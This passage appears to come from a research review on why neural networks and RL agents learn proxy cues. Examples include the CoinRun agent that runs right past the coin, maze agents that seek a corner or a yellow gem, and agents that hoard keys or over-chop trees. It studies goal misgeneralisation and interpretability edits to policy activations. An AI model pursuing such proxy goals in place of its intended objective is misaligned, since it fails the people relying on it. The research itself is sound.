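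The match with the parameter counts supports the simplicity hypothesis, but colour was also the easiest property to read from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, so both hypotheses predict a preference for colour. Scimeca and colleagues also ran the test on photographs of faces, where networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. None of the three could account for the networks' full accuracy, which suggests that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue.

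### Trading predictivity against availability

In 2023, Hermann and colleagues set a cue's predictivity and its availability separately. Each example contained a "core" cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a "shortcut" cue that was right less often but was amplified more to make it more available. Because the two cues were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. The researchers calculated how much it would and counted only reliance beyond that as bias.

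In one set of tests, the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. In images where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, a ResNet-18 was biased towards the shape that covered four times as much of the image, even when that shape was less predictive.

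Networks without nonlinear units showed little bias, which seems to contradict the two-cue example. The results differ because of noise in the cues. When each cue is sometimes wrong, each can correct some of the other's errors, and there is one best way to weight them. A linear classifier trained for long enough can find that weighting by giving the small cue a large weight. In the two-cue example, all weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ do equally well, so the larger cue keeps the greater weight it gains early in training. The goal's colour and shape in the yellow-line maze are redundant in the same way.

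Hermann and colleagues showed how amplification trades off against predictivity in a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the amplification and $\mu_i$ increases with predictivity. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.04. The less reliable cue would therefore need only about 1.24 times the amplification to have the larger product. The derivation assumes little noise and approximates the network's response, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

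They also trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in pictures with water or land backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, but the background influenced the networks more than it would an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown in the wrong setting. Researchers don't set a cue's availability directly in natural pictures like these, so they have to infer it from what a network learns. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. An availability score for a natural cue may therefore include some of its predictivity.

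### Two theoretical results from 2026

The compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a network learns the shortest description of its data, also makes a prediction about the amount of data. With $N$ training examples, the length to minimise is

$$\text{model cost} + N \times (\text{extra bits per label}).$$

The first term, the bits needed to describe the model, is fixed. The second, the bits needed to correct its mistakes, grows with every label the model fails to predict. Suppose colour matches the label in three out of four examples and shape matches it in all of them. Correcting the colour rule's mistakes takes about 0.81 bits per example. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the colour rule gives the shorter total up to about 1,230 examples, and the shape rule does after that.

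Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured digits with a small fully connected network. When colour predicted the correct label 75 per cent of the time and shape always did, the network relied on colour if it had few examples and on shape if it had many. In a different set-up, more data made the network less robust. Shape predicted the correct label 85 per cent of the time, and colour alone was uninformative. But a pattern along the edge of the image indicated which of two colour codes applied, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. The network relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the patterns with more.

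Across many such set-ups, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, which is impressive, though the range of tasks was narrow. The theory covers models that each use a single kind of feature. It predicts abrupt switches, whereas the real networks switched gradually.

On this account, more data of the same kind never makes an agent switch between two equally predictive cues, such as colour and shape in the yellow-line maze.

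LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a network through training. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match, which is the XOR rule. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a small fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a fresh batch of examples. Unlike much earlier theory, the proof covers the network without a linear approximation and with its layers trained together.

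It shows that the network learns the shortcut first. The third number predicts the label on its own, so gradient descent strengthens the network's response to it from the start. Neither the first number nor the second predicts the label alone, so gradient descent moves a hidden unit towards XOR only to the extent that its random starting weights already combine the two. Early in training, both responses grow by a similar proportion at each step, but the response to the shortcut also gets a boost that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

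Once the network relies mainly on the shortcut, its error on most examples shrinks, which weakens the signal from which it could learn XOR. The shortcut and XOR compete for a shared error, as the cues do in the two-cue example. By the end of training, accuracy is close to 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut is right and close to zero where it is wrong. The network has by then trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

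The theorem requires the exceptions to be very rare, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$, so their share shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. It also requires small starting weights and large batches. In simulations with 100 inputs and more frequent exceptions, some hidden units began to respond to XOR after about 500 steps, while others continued to respond to the shortcut.

In this model, XOR is slow to learn because it is complex, so the simplicity and salience hypotheses both predict the outcome. Distinguishing them would require amplifying the XOR inputs until the network learnt XOR faster than the shortcut, a case the theorem does not cover.

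### What changes in reinforcement learning

These results all concern classifiers, but the effect of a cue's size should carry over to agents, at least in a simple case. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right according to the sign of $f$ from the two-cue example, where $y$ is now the side the goal is on. A policy-gradient update multiplies an action's advantage by the slope of its log-probability, which is again a common factor times the inputs. The weights therefore change in the ratio 2 to 1, whichever action the agent took and however late the reward came. PPO's clipping can remove an action's effect on an update but cannot change this ratio.

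A deep network that receives images is much further from that case, because the relative sizes of the cues vary between observations and the hidden layers change during training. Given the experiments with classifiers, a cue's size and ease of extraction probably matter there too, but experiments on agents are needed to measure how much.

Because an agent collects its own experience, an early preference can change its later training data. An agent that has begun to find yellow objects takes shorter routes, so it collects fewer observations of the dead ends and distant corners where its network might have extracted shape most easily. This could strengthen or weaken the early preference. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so it is unclear what $N$ should be in the compression account. The switching points in that account and the sample sizes in the XOR proof therefore don't apply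 directly to agents.

Delayed reward makes the error signal less precise, because the hundred moves before a reward of 10 aren't labelled as good or bad. PPO relies on the critic to estimate which were good, and the critic has to learn its own cues. Since the actor and critic share most of the network in the maze experiments, a cue might become prominent because it helps predict reward, before it has much effect on the choice of actions. Something like starvation also seems plausible, because once the critic predicts the reward accurately, the advantages of good moves shrink, whichever cue the policy is using. But advantages are noisy and depend on the agent's recent behaviour, so the one-fifth figure in the two-cue example can't be used to estimate how much a second cue loses in a real agent.

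Values that an agent has already learnt can also inhibit the learning of new ones. The extreme result that a single simple cue can suppress 249 others is therefore only tentative evidence about agents, as is the finding that a network can prefer a less reliable cue.

An agent can also earn reward by repeating one action, without using any object in the image as a cue. If moving right is nearly always correct, the network can make that action more likely by adjusting a single constant in its output layer. A classifier could do the same if nearly all its training examples had the same label. Hermann and colleagues balanced the classes in their synthetic data, as experimenters usually do, so a constant answer was useless. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show whether an agent would rely more on a visible cue, such as a coin, or on a constant direction of movement.

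## Why do agents follow a position or direction instead of the rewarded object?

In CoinRun, a Procgen game with a coin at the end of each level, an agent can learn either to pursue the visible coin or to keep moving right. It starts at the left and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach the coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues, who first released their results in 2021, used PPO to train agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to the end wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach.

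The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and this happened with several training seeds. They still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so this was not a capability failure. They touched the coin in some episodes, but so would an agent that couldn't see it, because the coin is sometimes in the way. Shah and colleagues got the same result with ten seeds, using a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, so the result doesn't depend on PPO or on an agent that sees only one frame at a time.

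In a maze version of the experiment, the agent was a mouse that started at the bottom left, and the reward was a piece of cheese. The walls changed from level to level in training, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

### Is a position simpler than an object?

In 2021, the researchers suggested that the proxy is simple in terms of actions in both the maze and CoinRun. Their published paper says only that the proxy in CoinRun "appears to be easier for the agent to learn".

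A reader of the 2021 account objected that reaching the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The objection has some force, because a CoinRun agent can get most of the way by moving right constantly and jumping when something is in front of it. In a maze, the route to the upper right may go left or down for a while, so the agent has to work out from the walls which way to turn. Mazes also vary in size, with padding around the smaller ones, so the corner of the maze may not be the corner of the picture.

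A preference for simpler goals would explain why an agent goes to the corner, as long as the corner is a simpler goal than the cheese, which it probably is. Both goals require the agent to detect the walls, but to pursue the cheese it must also find the cheese in the image and be able to plan a route to any square. To pursue the corner, it only needs routes to one destination.

This also makes the maze result harder to interpret. The cheese was always in the same place during training, so the agent never practised going down a side passage and stopping there. It may have missed the cheese partly because it hadn't learned how to reach it, and not only because it wasn't inclined to.

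The reader also suggested that correcting the agent should take fewer well-chosen training levels when the proxy and the goal are closer in simplicity. CoinRun doesn't fit this very well, because the difference in simplicity looks large there, yet placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

### How often the agent can see the coin

CoinRun agents may also ignore the coin because they can't see it for most of a training episode. The picture follows the agent and shows only the part of the level around it, so the coin doesn't come into view until the agent has nearly finished. Until then, even an agent that pursued coins would have to run right.

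A small example shows how this could affect learning. Suppose an agent chooses only between left and right, and its probability of moving right increases with

$$f = b + wc,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w$ is the weight on the coin. The cue $c$ is 1 if a coin is in view on the right, −1 if one is in view on the left, and 0 if there is no coin in view. Both $b$ and $w$ start at zero. A training level takes 100 steps, with the coin in view for the last 15, and moving right has the same advantage over moving left at every step.

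All 100 steps increase $b$, but only 15 of them increase $w$. Those 15 steps, when a coin is in view, also have a slightly smaller effect because $f$ is already higher there. The coin's weight $w$ therefore never exceeds 15 per cent of the constant $b$. If a coin later appears on the left, $f = b - w$ is at least $0.85b$, so the agent will usually keep moving right.

The numbers are invented and a real network is far more complicated, but the imbalance comes from how often each cue is available, and would arise even if the coin were easy to see and recognise. This is close to what Langosco and colleagues mean by density. Differences in availability can't explain the maze result, because the agent sees the whole maze, including the cheese, at every step.

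### A wall the agent could walk through

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be moving in a fixed direction or heading for the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall".

The critic, which estimates future reward, behaved differently. The researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall. An agent that chose its actions by the critic's estimates would have stayed there, but PPO uses the critic only to calculate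 training updates.

The actor and critic share most of their network but learn different proxies, probably because they do different jobs. A constant push to the right is useful to the actor, but the critic has to predict how likely the agent is to finish the level. That probability rises as the agent leaves hazards behind, so a constant estimate is of little use, and the critic needs something in the image that indicates how far the agent has got.

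The coin and the end wall appear together and both indicate the end of a training level, but the wall takes up much more of the picture. The critic's reliance on the wall over the coin is therefore the best evidence in these experiments that salience affects which cue it uses, although Langosco and colleagues did not measure how quickly a critic learns from either object alone. The wall's long vertical edge may also be easier for the network to detect than the small round coin.

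### Why the network seemed to value the coin

An earlier study of CoinRun had seemed to show that the coin mattered. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 2 billion time steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. They then used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations in one of its layers. The version they used is

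$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,\mathrm{d}\alpha.$$

Here $A(x)$ is the list of activations that picture $x$ produces in the layer, $F$ is the rest of the critic, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The calculation raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the critic's estimate as they rise. The resulting entries sum to the difference between the estimate for this picture and the estimate when every activation is zero.

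One group of activations responded to coins and usually had a positive attribution. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The network responded to it as it would to a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step.

On the test levels from the moved-coin experiment, this published network ignored the coin and ran to the end, just as the experiment's own agents had. Repeating the attribution analysis on those levels showed that the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. No single feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings, and some features responded to coins along with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

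Hilton replied that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had reservations about the new attribution analysis. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so they were less familiar to the network than the researchers had realised. The researchers had also used the test levels to select the important features and to measure their attribution, so a coin feature with a small attribution might have been present but not selected. If its attribution really had shrunk, he thought this was probably both because the moved coin activated the feature less and because the critic used the feature less.

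In the original article, Hilton and colleagues had already pointed out a deeper problem. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All of these give the same estimate on every training level, so you can't tell from a correct estimate how the network would respond to a coin on its own.

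The same problem affects saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's output. Despite the name, they do not measure how quickly a network learns from a cue. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used these maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it with counterfactuals, asking what the agent would do if something in the game were different. After trying this with three types of map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

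Moving the coin is a counterfactual test of this kind. If the agent were following the coin, it should have gone wherever the coin was. Langosco and colleagues also made a saliency map of their critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Researchers can also change the network instead of the game. Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to remove the effect of the feature that responded to buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a map, because it shows that the agent was using the feature. When they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the failure rate was 32.20 per cent, so the edited network must have had other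 ways of detecting them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left but not for coins. Editing out the coin feature would have directly tested whether the agent needed it.

### An agent that sometimes goes to the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, this agent's cheese could be anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the upper right of the maze, rather than only in the corner. In new mazes with cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the upper right corner.

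To find out what the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner depended on, the researchers selected mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the two split. They excluded mazes with cheese in the training region, leaving 5,239 episodes. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and when it was close to the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

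| Distances in the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance between the cheese and the corner contributes most. Leaving out either of the other two makes little difference, presumably because cheese that is near in a straight line is often also a short walk away.

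Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that simply takes the quickest route to the cheese, because cheese two squares away may be thirty steps away if there is a wall in between. Mini and colleagues nevertheless concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. They were less sure of this effect than of the effect of step count, and it was less consistent in other agents. They fitted the same regression to 13 agents whose cheese had appeared in regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. All 13 were more attracted to cheese that was closer to the corner, and to cheese that was fewer steps away. A shorter straight-line distance made the cheese more attractive to nine of them, made no difference to three and had the opposite effect on one.

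These results make sense given what the 5 by 5 training levels required. The agent always started far from the cheese, and moving towards the upper right always brought it closer. It needed the cheese's exact location only near the end, so it could have earned full reward by following a rule such as "head for the upper right, and go to any cheese that is close". Training did not determine what the agent should do about cheese in the lower left. Agents trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only in the upper right 2 by 2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 region at all.

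Mini and colleagues then looked for activations inside the network that represent the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the picture. They identified eleven channels by eye that had high activations wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

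Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations could also redirect the agent. Setting a single activation in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

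In another experiment, the researchers recorded the agent's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it moved. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. They also compared a maze that had an open path to the far upper-right corner with one that didn't, and adding that difference drew the agent to the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese difference did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

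An agent that goes to the corner may therefore still be tracking the cheese. The agent had at least two goals, and which one it pursued depended on the maze. This is hard to reconcile with the version of the simplicity hypothesis in which an agent learns only the simplest goal that fits its training. It fits better with a weaker version, in which the agent learns something more complicated only where training requires it, because the agent did need to respond to cheese near the corner.

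### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, the proxy is a step towards the reward rather than the place where the reward is. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. When it touches a key, the key is added to its inventory. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests.

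Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This delayed the reward and so lowered the discounted return. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display at the top of the picture.

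Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learnt this goal partly because keys are less sparse than the reward. This is plausible early in training, when an agent moving almost at random often finds a key but no chest. But opening a chest, which earns the reward, uses up a key, so a competent agent collects keys about as often as it earns rewards, though the keys come sooner.

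The scarcity of keys in training may be just as important. With four keys and eight chests, there is always a chest for every key, so the critic can learn to raise its estimate whenever the agent picks one up. PPO will then reinforce picking up keys before the agent reaches a chest. A fifth key is useless in a maze with four chests, but the agent never encountered such a surplus in training. Collecting every key therefore earned the same reward as collecting a key only if there was a chest left for it, and the rule of collecting every key has one fewer condition.

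The inventory mistake suggests that the agent was responding to what keys look like. An agent that tracked which keys it could still use would have no reason to approach the ones it already held. The mistake may have been rare in training because the agent could spend its keys quickly, so it seldom had many on display. Langosco and colleagues did not vary the size or colour of the keys and chests, so we don't know whether keys were also more salient than chests.

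### Learning to chop first and to stop later

If agents favour simple solutions, one might expect them to learn a simple policy first and a more complex one later. Shah and colleagues describe such a case in Tree Gridworld, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. The world is a 10 by 10 grid that starts with ten trees. When there are $n$ trees left, the probability that a new one appears is

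$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

With five trees left, this is about 22 per cent. It falls to about 9 per cent with one left and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop freely when there are many trees and hold back when there are few. The world never resets, so the agent's earlier actions continue to affect it.

Shah and colleagues measured how readily the agent chopped at each number of trees, on a scale where 0 means acting at random and 1 means chopping as fast as possible. At first, the agent acted almost at random and there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, but it also chopped when only one to three trees were left. Most of the 256 copies of the world it trained in lost all their trees, and reward stayed near zero for a long time. The agent then learnt to leave the last few trees alone, and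 the trees recovered. By the end, it mostly ignored trees when there were six or fewer and chopped when there were seven or more.

The 256 copies shared one policy, so they are not independent repetitions, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other seeds. When they set the minimum probability of a new tree to zero, the agent chopped down every tree and could never recover.

The agent learnt the simpler policy, "chop trees", before "chop trees if there are at least seven". While the agent was clumsy, there were nearly always plenty of trees, and chopping faster brought more reward. It couldn't learn from scarcity until it chopped well enough to make trees scarce, so this order doesn't require a preference for simplicity.

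Early training left open what to do when trees were scarce, and the agent kept chopping as usual instead of holding back. This is some evidence for a simplicity bias, but other explanations also fit. A tree next to the agent is a local pattern that a small filter can detect, whereas the number of trees depends on the whole grid, so the agent probably learns to use the number more slowly. Chopping also brings an immediate reward, while the harm from chopping the last tree comes later. The agent eventually abandoned the simple policy once deforestation had left it earning little reward.

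### Simplicity, salience or density?

Most of these results have more than one plausible explanation.

| Case | Simplicity | Salience | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun actor moves right | Fits: mostly a constant push | No direct comparison, since a direction is not a visible object | Fits: the coin is usually out of view |
| CoinRun critic responds to the wall | Possible: a wall may be easier to describe | Fits: the wall is larger | Doesn't fit: wall and coin appear together |
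| Maze agent goes to the corner | Fits: one fixed destination | Possible: the cheese is small | Doesn't fit: the cheese is always in view |
| Agent collects surplus keys | Fits: one condition fewer | Unknown | Fits best early in training |
| Agent chops the last trees | Fits: no need to count | Fits: a nearby tree is easier to detect | Fits: chopping pays at once |

Simplicity is consistent with most of the cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people judged what was simple after seeing what the agents did. None of these experiments measured simplicity in the way Scimeca and colleagues did for image classifiers, by counting parameters. Comparing the wording of the goals doesn't solve this, since "go to the corner" is no shorter than "go to the cheese".

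The maze with cheese fixed in the corner is probably the best evidence for the simplicity explanation, since density can't explain it. But a network may also learn faster when it doesn't have to find a small object in the picture, as the salience hypothesis would predict. Separating the two explanations would require making the cheese larger or brighter and seeing whether the agent still went to the corner. The corner would be as simple a destination as before, so if enough agents switched to the cheese, simplicity alone could not account for their original choice.

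## Why did maze agents trained on a yellow line choose a yellow gem over a red line?

Langosco and colleagues found that a maze agent trained on a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line 89 per cent of the time. That figure comes from 102 episodes and excludes those where the agent had to cross one object to reach the other. They interpreted this as a preference for colour over shape. Position can't explain the choice, because the line was placed randomly during training and both objects were placed randomly in the test.

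In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent almost always went to the star. Across the two experiments, agents favoured the gem when it was yellow but not when it was red, so they are probably not simply drawn to gems. But they favoured yellow over red both times, so the results could also reflect something particular to those two colours.

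Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined the result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They started with the original code and settings and found a problem with the images.

### The line that disappeared

The original mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. In the largest ones, shrinking the picture for the agent leaves each square only 2 or 3 pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking hid the line in about half and the gem in about 20 per cent. Objects that remained visible were often just 1 to 4 coloured pixels.

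The agent may therefore have "chosen" the gem in many episodes because it couldn't see the line. To estimate how much this matters, suppose an agent has no preference. If it sees only one object, it goes to that one; otherwise, it picks each object half the time. If the line disappears in 50 per cent of mazes and the gem independently disappears in 20 per cent, the agent sees only the gem in 40 per cent and only the line in 10 per cent. It reaches the gem first whenever it sees only the gem, and in half of the 50 per cent of mazes where it sees both objects or neither, for a total of 65 per cent. The total is the same if the objects tend to disappear together, because it depends only on the difference between the two disappearance rates.

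Visibility alone is therefore far from enough to explain the 89 per cent, but it could make a moderate preference look strong. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak for this reason.

The shrinking probably affected training too, by often making the yellow line invisible. An agent that could only head for a visible line would have done badly, so it may also have learnt to search, for example by following the left-hand wall. Some agents in the later experiments could search, as they took an average of 38 steps to reach one of two invisible objects, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

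The original objects also had smaller flaws. The yellow gem was a slightly different shade from the yellow line. The red line had a few yellow pixels, which, if anything, should have made the agents more likely to choose it.

### The same test in a smaller maze

To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off. They used only 5 by 5 mazes, in which both shapes remained visible after shrinking. They also removed dead ends so that an agent could always go round one object to reach the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

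The first agent they trained on a yellow line in this maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The disappearing line was therefore a flaw in the original experiment but not the only cause of its result.

They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They again counted 80 per cent as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and navigated as well as before. Several navigated well but had no preference.

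The result changed when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, the agents went back to preferring the gem, but some of them navigated much worse.

A preference for colour over shape does not easily explain these results. The red and green lines have the same shape, and neither is yellow. Agents should have chosen the gem over both lines if they favoured yellow, or over neither if they favoured lines.

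### How the network receives yellow

Yellow reaches the network as red plus green, so against a black background the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
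| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and get the same reward. An agent that used mainly the green channel would barely detect a red line, so it would go to the yellow gem, but it could easily detect a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore proposed that the agents that preferred the green line to the yellow gem had learnt to find their goal mainly through the green channel, and that those that preferred the gem to the green line had used the red one.

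This doesn't quite explain why an agent would prefer the green line to the gem. Both objects are fully bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel and ignored shape should have no preference. A simple model with invented numbers shows what else might be needed. Suppose an agent's attraction to a line is $r$ if the line is visible in the red channel, plus $g$ if it is visible in the green. The gem has the wrong shape, so its attraction is multiplied by $m$ ($m = 1$ means the agent ignores shape). With $m = 0.8$ and $r + g = 10$, the yellow gem has an attraction of 8, however the 10 is split between $r$ and $g$.

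| Channel the agent mainly uses | $r$ | $g$ | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Prefers the green line to the gem, and the gem to the red line |
| Red | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | Prefers the red line to the gem, and the gem to the green line |
| Both equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Prefers the gem to either line |

All three agents are equally attracted to the yellow line they trained on and equally sensitive to shape. They differ only in how they divide their reliance between the two channels, yet one appears to prefer shape when the line is green and colour when it is red. If $m$ were 1, the gem would have an attraction of 10 and no line could be more attractive. An agent that prefers the green line must therefore be at least slightly sensitive to shape or slightly averse to red. So the channels can explain why a small sensitivity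 to shape sometimes decides the outcome, but they don't show that shape has no influence.

The poor navigation with a blue line is also puzzling, because the yellow gem was still visible in both of its usual channels. The behaviour of some agents trained on a red line offers a possible explanation. When they had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, they reached the red line first in more than 80 per cent of episodes, which is more often than one would expect if they merely ignored the other line and sometimes stepped on it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall. An agent that mistook a blue line for a wall might well get stuck in a small maze.

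### Removing the background textures

Agents chose the gem over the red line much more consistently than over the green line. This is odd if the channels matter, because red and green contribute equally to yellow, so about as many agents should have relied on one as on the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly distributed among the three channels. A bright line is harder to pick out in a channel where the background is also bright, so the textures could have made one channel more useful than the other.

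They tested this by training 100 new agents on a yellow line against a plain black background. The results for the red line and the green line now looked much more alike. When they used a grey background instead, the difference disappeared, although more agents navigated badly. The background was unrelated to the reward and was the same for both objects in any maze, but it influenced which object the agents chose.

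This is good evidence for the salience hypothesis, because changing the background changes how clearly the line stands out in each channel but not how simple "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are to state. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not measure how quickly agents learn to find the line through each channel, so the link with learning speed is an inference.

The agents trained on black backgrounds also had to choose between a red line and a green line. They split about evenly, as one would expect if the choice of channel were arbitrary. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they had learnt to use both channels. Agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse than those that preferred the green one, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

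### Testing the channel explanation

If this explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line probably uses the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, using each agent's preference between the two lines to predict its preference between the gem and the red line. The $R^2$ was 0.56, so the regression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents, less than the researchers had expected.

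Random measurement error can't account for much of the remaining 44 per cent, because each preference is based on 1,000 levels, which gives a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. Some of the 44 per cent may arise because the regression fits a straight line. In the model above, the agent that uses both channels equally is indifferent between the two lines but clearly prefers the gem to the red line, so the relationship wouldn't be a straight line even if channels fully explained the preferences.

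Some agents fit the explanation poorly. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In the model, this requires a strong sensitivity to shape. For example, if $r$ is 4 and $g$ is 6, the agent can prefer the red line to the gem only if $m$ is below 0.4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learnt about both shape and colour, and given more weight to shape.

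Another result fits the explanation less well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was visible in only one channel. Because these agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each object. The researchers say they can't explain this.

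This might be related to the agents' apparent avoidance of green lines. A yellow line is visible in the green channel, where these agents had never seen a goal, so training did not determine how they should respond to one there. Some networks might have ended up avoiding anything bright in that channel, while others might have ignored the channel and chosen by shape. This is a guess, but one could test it by offering the same agents a yellow line and a red line.

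### Luck and outliers

In all these comparisons, agents with the same training and reward came to prefer different objects, and only their random seeds differed. Changing the seed was enough to produce an agent that competently pursued the yellow gem instead of one that competently pursued the green line. The seed determined both the network's starting weights and the levels on which the agent trained, so the experiments can't show which was responsible.

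A preference near 50 per cent could arise because the agent is equally attracted to both objects in every maze, or because it consistently goes to one object in some mazes and to the other in the rest. Dorn and colleagues tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment affect which goal an agent pursues. An average over 1,000 levels would not show such an effect.

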